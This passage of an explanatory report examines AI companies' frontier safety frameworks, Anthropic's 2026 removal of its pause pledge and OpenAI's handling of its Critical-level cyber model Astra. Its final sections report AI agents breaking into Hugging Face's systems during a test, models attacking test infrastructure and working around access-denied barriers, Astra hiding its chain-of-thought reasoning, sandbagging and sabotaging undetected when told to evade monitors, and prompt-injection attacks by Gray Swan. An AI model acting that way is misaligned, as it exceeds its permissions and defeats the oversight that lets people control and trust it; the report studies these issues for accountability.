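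METR records whether a framework contains such conditions, while Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the contents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from practices in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, which Siméon Campos and others had adapted to AI in an earlier framework. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the study gives a score, the relevant quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the grading.

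Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

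Companies often object that a stricter commitment would be impractical. The ceiling is useful because that objection is harder to believe when a competitor already makes the commitment. Governance has the largest gap between ceiling and median, and it requires the least new science. Banks, for example, have long had auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The ceiling for risk analysis is much lower, which suggests that copying competitors would not be enough there and companies would have to develop new methods.

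All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, meaning the most risk they would accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. The probability tends to be missing. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, gives a severity of thousands of deaths, but not how likely those deaths would have to be before OpenAI considered the risk intolerable. xAI does give a probability of sorts, "non-trivial", but nobody can measure it.

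Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. They typically addressed loss of control by describing research they hoped to do rather than measures they would take. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious decisions such as a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge important limits. They scored documents, as the Midas Project mostly had, so a company with excellent security and a policy with little detail would score badly. They looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was, and the scoring involved subjective judgment. The benchmark also favours their own view of what risk management should look like, since Campos is one of them. Anthropic's 34% measures how well its documents met the benchmark's criteria, not how close the company is to being safe.

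The finding about risk tolerance is more solid than the overall scores because anyone can check whether a framework gives a probability. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies' own use than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes a similar view of one of the more detailed frameworks. It says OpenAI's second version is clearly better than the first but "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

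### How the thresholds have moved

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Companies don't always publish a list of changes when they revise a framework, so readers can struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Revisions have both strengthened and weakened commitments.

xAI's figure of a hundred deaths first appeared in a draft that xAI (2025) published in February 2025, and survived into the August version. By the end of December xAI (2025) was quoting California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which counts the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is a lower line, especially because it includes injuries. In June 2026 xAI (2026) organised its risks to follow the EU's code of practice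 and counted harms to "fundamental rights, or society as a whole" among those that could matter. Harms of that kind are much harder to express as a number.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, mostly added to the previous one. It introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation and expanded its treatment of models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Google DeepMind, 2025). The previous version had taken an exploratory approach to such interference, with warning levels for when a model starts to reason deceptively, and the new one added further protocols.

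Five months earlier, OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion about whether manipulation needed a threshold. It removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with them through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. It disclosed the removal in an attached list of changes. OpenAI brought manipulation back in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, where it calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may change its thresholds again soon, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August.

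Meta's revision is the hardest to classify. In version 1.1, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. This test is very demanding, because if two companies released equally capable models, each could truthfully say that its own model did not uniquely enable anything. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* explains that a model that gave an attacker significant help still needed mitigations before an external release, but only a model that met the stricter test could lead Meta to stop development. The post also says that the threshold for cyberattacks seems very high.

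In April 2026 Meta replaced this with a test of whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. The old wording remains only in one part of the Critical level, for models whose risks Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description is fair on this point, because a model can now meet the threshold even if other tools could have helped the attacker.

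The second version also adds loss of control. Meta looks for failures in its ability to keep a model under control, which depends on evaluating the model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. A model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently would threaten Meta's ability to evaluate it. Meta doesn't try to list the disasters that an uncontrolled model might cause, since many of them would be impossible to foresee, and so it avoids having to estimate a death toll for something that has never happened.

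However, Meta's new wording on halting development is softer. In version 1.1, Meta promised that if it could not mitigate the risks of a model at the critical threshold, "we will stop development". It now promises to continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The two rules should lead to the same decision if Meta applies the new one strictly, but a company can dispute whether a risk is acceptable much more easily than whether it has stopped development.

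### Marginal-risk clauses

Some companies also include a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company judge its model by the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. Under OpenAI's clause, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

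Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could allow this, but would still require OpenAI to have better safeguards than the rival.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it assesses whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are adequate. The clause's conditions don't apply to that part of the assessment.

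The argument for these clauses is fairly strong. OpenAI points out that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the risk once another company has released a model carelessly. An attacker whom a careful company turns away can use the careless company's model. If the careful company keeps its restrictions anyway, it loses customers and medical researchers lose a useful tool, while the attack remains about as likely. A fixed limit would then penalise the careful company and might push business towards the careless one.

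The trouble comes when several companies reason this way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead to a collective weakening of standards. Suppose each company accepts a release if it adds no more than 10% to the risk that already exists, since 10% doesn't seem like a meaningful increase. The first release raises the risk to 1.1 times its original level. The next company measures its 10% from there, and so on. After seven releases the risk is

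1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

times what it was. It has almost doubled, and every company has followed its rule.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would slow the lowering of safeguards, but it doesn't set a minimum. Whenever the least careful company lowers its safeguards, the others may lower theirs too, provided they stay slightly ahead. The requirement is also hard to check because OpenAI would need to know how well a rival's safeguards work, and companies publish little about that.

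A fixed baseline avoids the problem because competitors' releases don't change it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but it lets the baseline move when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs, which is the decision that costs money.

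### Deriving a threshold from an acceptable risk

Companies could instead work out their capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. To do this, a company or regulator needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to the harm. They can use it to estimate which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in this indirect way, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

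This illustration uses the British nuclear industry's limit of one in ten thousand per year as the most that one AI model may add to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people. The limit is probably too generous here, since the British figure concerns a single death. The other inputs are invented.

Suppose that five small groups each year would attempt such an attack with the model's help. Of the groups that complete the laboratory work, one in fifty would go on to kill more than a thousand people. Let *u* be the amount by which the model raises a group's chance of completing the laboratory work. The added risk per year is roughly

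5 × 0.02 × *u* = 0.1*u*

Setting this equal to 0.0001 gives *u* = 0.001. Without safeguards, the model reaches the limit when it adds a tenth of a percentage point to a group's chance of completing the work. If safeguards stop a share *s* of the attempts, the model can add more:

*u* = 0.001 ÷ (1 − *s*)

A company could estimate *u* by having volunteers attempt a harmless version of the laboratory task, some with the model and some without. The last column below shows roughly how many volunteers each group would need to detect an effect of that size. The numbers are based on a 1% success rate without the model, and on the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% chance of a false alarm.

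| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | Most the model may add to the chance of success | Volunteers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 percentage points | 163,000 |
| 95% | 2 percentage points | 760 |
| 99% | 10 percentage points | 85 |

A laboratory course for 163,000 volunteers is impractical, so in this example no practical trial could show that the model is safe without safeguards. A trial with 85 people in each group is realistic, but a company that relied on it would also have to show that its safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, and measuring the safeguards would then be harder than measuring the model.

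The answer also depends heavily on the guesses. If one in ten successful groups, instead of one in fifty, would go on to kill a thousand people, every figure in the middle column falls to a fifth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety. A company whose estimate could be off by a factor of five could require safeguards at a fifth of the calculated level. They would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds now, and err on the side of safety, than wait for better data.

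Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold is useful even when the inputs to the estimate are very uncertain, because it makes motivated reasoning harder. A company that has already written down one in ten thousand can't easily decide, once it has an expensive model to sell, that one in a thousand was acceptable all along. The threshold also leaves the company free to replace one safeguard with a better one, because it limits the risk instead of prescribing particular measures. A critic who thinks that fifty groups would attempt an attack, not five, can show how that changes the estimate, which isn't possible when the threshold is only an adjective like "meaningful".

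They don't want the calculation to make the decision by itself, though, and think companies should consider other evidence when they set capability thresholds.

Beyond the calculation above, Raman and colleagues advise testers to look at how capabilities interact, since a model that plans experiments fairly well might become much more dangerous when someone connects it to another model or tool. They also recommend comparing the risk with an appropriate base case to tell a minimal increase from a substantial one, which raises the same question about baselines as the marginal-risk clauses. They add that some harms, such as large-scale discrimination, need qualitative judgment as well as numbers.

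The first number in the calculation, one in ten thousand, depends on how much danger people are willing to accept in exchange for what a model offers, and on who would be in danger, so testing can't determine it. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, have to meet stricter risk thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues mention public consultation as one way to involve the people affected, and Raman and colleagues want companies to set thresholds together with outside groups. In the published frameworks, the company usually chooses the threshold.

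## Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause pledge in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy and dropped its original promise to pause. It now promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations. India had announced the New Delhi pledges, which Anthropic joined, five days earlier.

### The pause rule until 2026

The original promise last appeared in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). When Anthropic had a notably more capable model, its staff had to show that the model was well below the next capability threshold. If they couldn't, the company had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold and apply the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

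If ASL-3 wasn't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, Anthropic would replace a released model with a weaker one, or delete weights that it couldn't secure. If a model in training was at least as capable as the one that required ASL-3, the rule was "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

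This was narrower than a general promise to stop, because training could resume once security was good enough, even if protections against misuse were not. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the original commitment as a pause in development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't implement adequate mitigations before the next level. But under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

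### The promises in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its rivals do. The recommendations still include capability thresholds and the mitigations Anthropic thinks each one requires, but the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

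The promises to delay are in an appendix, and they apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. In version 3.0, this meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
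| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Delay until Anthropic's own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| At least one of those competitors can't make a strong argument | No promise to delay |
| Unclear evidence about competitors | Use its best judgment |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but this would not necessarily involve delaying anything.

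A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had to act as though the model had. Under version 3.0, by contrast, a promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

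Suppose a new model can help a well-funded team of experts design a pathogen far worse than COVID-19, but can't do much AI research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a model of roughly this kind to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet written but promised to write before training or deploying such a model. Under version 3.0, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends a much stricter standard to the industry, that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get around the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic has not committed to holding the model back if it can't meet that standard, because the model isn't "highly capable".

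The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. But if they go ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees Anthropic's mission, must now explicitly approve it. This requirement improves on the earlier footnote.

Much of the new policy is about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report that assesses the risk that remains after mitigations and explains whether the benefits justify it. If the company relies on comparisons with competitors, it must describe how their models and safeguards compare with its own, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is fairly close to the exception METR suggested in 2023, though METR wanted a developer to first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger. Outside experts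 must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and redacts information readers need to judge the risk.

Anthropic will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are "not hard commitments" but against which it will publicly grade itself. One goal was to build a method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders it pays to find flaws through its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Another goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The goals are useful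 and the deadlines make delays visible, but Anthropic could meet every goal and still have a model that it can't make safe.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. The two promises to delay have the same wording in version 3.4 (2026) as in version 3.0, and METR still listed 3.4 as the latest version in November.

Version 3.1, in April, came closest to restoring the old pledge by adding that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover. This addition only obliges Anthropic to consider a pause, and the company described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel weapons as a model that could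 replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit.

The July revision changed what counts as highly capable. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

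Anthropic explains that the second test measures the overall pace of progress. Suppose researchers' efforts normally multiply the effective computing power behind AI by nine each year. Without AI tools, growth would now slow to threefold a year, but the tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the speed of progress, because ninefold growth would take two years without them. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. It would look for something like 81-fold growth in a year. This is defensible, since a steady trend may well continue, but AI could be doing a great deal of AI research before either promise to delay applies.

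### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic removed the pledge mainly because it thought the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence others. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

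Some invented numbers show how a pause could even increase the risk. Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon from the newest generation of models. A quarter of them use Anthropic's model, which stops 95% of attempts. The rest use competitors' models, which stop 80%. The number who succeed is

250 × 0.05 + 750 × 0.20 = 162.5

If Anthropic pauses and everyone goes to its competitors instead, the number becomes

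1,000 × 0.20 = 200

Anthropic has given up its sales, and 37 or 38 more people have got the help they wanted.

The argument is strongest for this sort of misuse, because an attacker can switch models. It is weaker for the risk that Anthropic loses control of its own model or that a spy steals it, because a pause removes much of that risk and doesn't make competitors' models harder to control. Anthropic could reply that by pausing it would still lose the chance to do research that might make those models safer. The argument also assumes that competitors behave the same way whatever Anthropic does. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety encourages other companies to race on both, which is a bad trade if the safety standards at the top are still inadequate.

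In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. The first is that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which leaves the risk neither clearly low nor clearly high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because newer models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, but uncertainty about the risk is a poor argument for getting other companies and governments to do the same.

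Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected the dangers to be obvious when models reached the higher thresholds, and governments to help. Instead, policymakers had come to prioritise competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States.

Finally, companies may be unable to meet the highest standards by themselves. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the top level of security for model weights, which aims to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. A company that promised to pause until it reached that level might have to pause indefinitely.

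Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its highest levels, and it considered defining them in a way that made compliance easy and kept the pause pledge on paper. It decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy and that it was better to admit the problem openly. This counts in its favour, because a reader of version 3.0 can see exactly what the company no longer promises, which would have been much harder to work out from a weak definition of ASL-4.

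### Whether the old pledge was ever a limit

The first argument against the change concerns its timing. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where the requirements would be hard to meet. But a promise to pause matters most when they are hard to meet. If a company withdraws the promise as that point approaches, critics can reasonably conclude that it would have kept the promise only while doing so was not too difficult.

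The old text strengthens this criticism. Nine months earlier, in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had described its required safeguards as achievable with sufficient investment and planning, although it hadn't yet written the ones for ASL-4. The policy already had an exception for careless rivals, and Anthropic said the situation it was worried about had not arisen. It could therefore have kept the pledge and used the exception only if it needed to.

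Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and expected it to upset some people. He replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

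He is right about the text. But if, as he says, Anthropic could always revise the pause away, outsiders were wrong to treat it as a fixed limit, and other companies' pledges deserve the same suspicion unless someone else can enforce them.

The pledge still changed what Anthropic did when the burden of complying was reasonable. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 without being certain that it had to, and it credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous content. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge if complying had been very burdensome.

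Anthropic has since slowed its development of new models, though no rule required it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November 2026 that the early training of its next model would be delayed by six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety isn't satisfactory by January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

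The six-week delay is decent evidence that the line added in version 3.1 was sincere. Amodei described the delays as costly, and Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, when investors were watching closely. The delay also shows that the company thinks a pause can be worthwhile even if its rivals keep going. But six weeks is very different from an open-ended halt, and Amodei stressed that the delay was not a response to any particular safety problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing in November, but its policy did not require the delay.

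### Two readings of the Seoul commitments

In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that its policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments. It doesn't mention them in version 3.0 or 3.4.

On a lenient reading, the change is compatible with what Anthropic signed. The Seoul preamble allows a company's approach to evolve if the company publishes its reasons, and Anthropic published a long explanation with the new text. Since companies choose their own thresholds and needn't base them on capabilities alone, Anthropic could also decide that a risk is intolerable only when its model adds substantially to the existing danger. It could then release a model in a dangerous world and still comply with the halt clause. The Risk Reports arguably do more for transparency than anything in the old policy. Anthropic also remains bound by the Seoul pledge, to the extent that a voluntary pledge is binding, even if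 its own policy doesn't repeat it.

The stricter reading starts from the halt clause in paragraph IV, which makes no exception for what competitors do. A company can change how it measures risk or which safeguards it uses, but on this reading it can't drop the promise to halt. Version 3.0 allows what paragraph IV rules out. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models, and it may then go ahead.

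The stricter reading seems more convincing, mainly because it is hard to identify Anthropic's intolerable-risk threshold under the lenient one. The obvious candidates are the capability thresholds in its recommendations to the industry. If those are the thresholds, Anthropic has openly declined to promise that it will stop when it can't meet the mitigations they call for. If they aren't, the company needs another threshold, and its judgment in each Risk Report that the benefits outweigh the risks is not one that outsiders could check in advance. The old footnote had a smaller version of the same problem, since it also let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of a rival.

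Rewriting a policy is not the same as developing or deploying a model above the threshold, so none of this proves that Anthropic has broken the halt clause. The stronger complaint is that its published framework no longer contains the stopping procedure that paragraph IV requires.

It is unclear whether the UK, South Korea or any other summit host raised this with Anthropic. The company's announcement mentions no discussion with them, and the Seoul commitments don't make any government responsible for objecting. Anthropic also removed the policy's promise to notify the US government, its home government, whenever a model needed protections stronger than the company's basic standard. It handles its legal duties in separate documents, so it may still have to give officials some of this information.

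## OpenAI's first model at its Critical cyber threshold

While Anthropic was giving up its pause pledge, OpenAI still had one in its Preparedness Framework. It had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the summer of 2026, its model Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first reported case of a Seoul signatory's model reaching the top level of the company's own framework. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, after deciding that its safeguards were good enough.

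### What High and Critical mean

The second version of the framework, from April 2025, was in force, and OpenAI still linked to it when announcing Astra's level. Its cyber levels mostly concern how much of an attack a model can carry out by itself. A model reaches a level if it meets either of two tests.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention |
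| Second test | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
| Expected harm | Many more attacks of the existing kinds | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems |
| Duties during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment if staff use the model on a large scale | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical standards, then apply safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
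| Duties before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. "Hardened" means well defended.

The boundary between High and Critical is unclear. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said that High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. A High model may therefore do some of what a Critical model does, but against fewer systems or with more human help. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

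For the High threshold, OpenAI listed several pages of example safeguards and ways to test them, such as hiring experts to try to get past a model's refusals or measuring how quickly staff fix a known weakness. It provided no such list for Critical. It had said it expected to update the framework before a model reached that threshold, but it had not promised to.

The Safety Advisory Group only gives advice. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. Nobody outside OpenAI has a formal say in the decision.

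### From 7 August to 3 September

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its security when it got the first worrying results for Astra.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring all agentic use of Astra, including during training.

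This was much less than a halt. The halt rule applies once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI had only concluded that Astra might have. But the framework also requires extra safeguards while OpenAI develops a model it forecasts will reach Critical. Pausing the work that had inadequate security seems to satisfy that requirement.

A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was also still on hold. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI restarted the run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August.

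On 1 September OpenAI published its evidence that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) during the test.

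Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

This is strong evidence of skill, but one browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have had further evidence, or it may have decided to be cautious. It deserves some credit for not arguing over the word "many" to avoid the label.

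OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It initially limited the model's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

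### Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule

On a strict reading, OpenAI did not follow the rule. It had to specify Critical standards before continuing development, and it hadn't published any that resembled its detailed examples for High. A short passage in *Path to Astra* requires safeguards for Critical models to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking hardened targets, and to rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model itself. These goals don't specify how many attempts may succeed or how quickly the safeguards must act. OpenAI had nevertheless restarted its largest training run four days before it named Astra Critical.

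OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because the framework requires it to specify standards but not to publish them or express them as numbers. By 18 August OpenAI had defined stricter isolation for Astra's training and testing, and paused workloads that didn't comply. Its monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing concerning activity. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI could fairly argue that it had specified a Critical standard for security and halted work that didn't meet it. The defence is weaker for misuse, because it is hard to find a standard in the August and September posts that safeguards could clearly fail to meet.

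The timing also made the rule easier to satisfy. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a formal finding, and by then it had also judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It therefore never publicly acknowledged at the same time that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI used those days to improve its security, but a less careful company could keep training during such a gap while it gathered more evidence.

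In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards were adequate in themselves. It did not invoke its marginal-risk clause, which would have let it relax its safeguards because of a careless rival. The Seoul halt clause did not apply either, because the company had judged its mitigations sufficient.

### The evidence that the safeguards were adequate

To prevent misuse, OpenAI relied on the model's refusals, automated systems that detect dangerous requests, and investigations of suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

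That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten such prompts succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and the other layers should catch many of them or lead OpenAI to restrict the account. But *Path to Astra* gives no figure for how well all the layers work together. The framework also requires OpenAI to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the post gives only the scores. Readers can see that Astra did better than Sol, but not how far above the threshold 91.5% was. AI Lab Watch had criticised the same lack of a stated level of assurance in 2025.

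OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In the original test, models look for a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves they have broken into the assigned target. OpenAI took the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the models were not supposed to attack. Without its usual cyber safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on the infrastructure in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

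In a second test, models encountered a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and other safeguards would probably have stopped many of these attempts. Still, 19% is a lot for a model with Astra's skills. On 9 September OpenAI added to the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

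The most troubling evidence concerns OpenAI's monitors, which depend partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

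The framework requires that if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI responded that Astra evaded monitors mainly when told to, and was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on Astra's good behaviour in tests, and a model able to hide its reasoning could make those tests less informative. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought, and it is unclear whether it met the framework's requirement.

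Some of the evidence came from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in documents or web pages to redirect an agent. It estimated that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for Sol. The makers of the affected software can also confirm the two zero-days, which OpenAI was disclosing to them. The scores for finding and exploiting flaws are harder to check because they came from the version with Daybreak Blue access. Restricting that access protects the public, but it means most outsiders could not reproduce the scores with the public model.

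Accounts also differ on who was doing this work inside OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the first warning about Astra. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

### Pauses with other causes

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, often for reasons that had little to do with a capability threshold.

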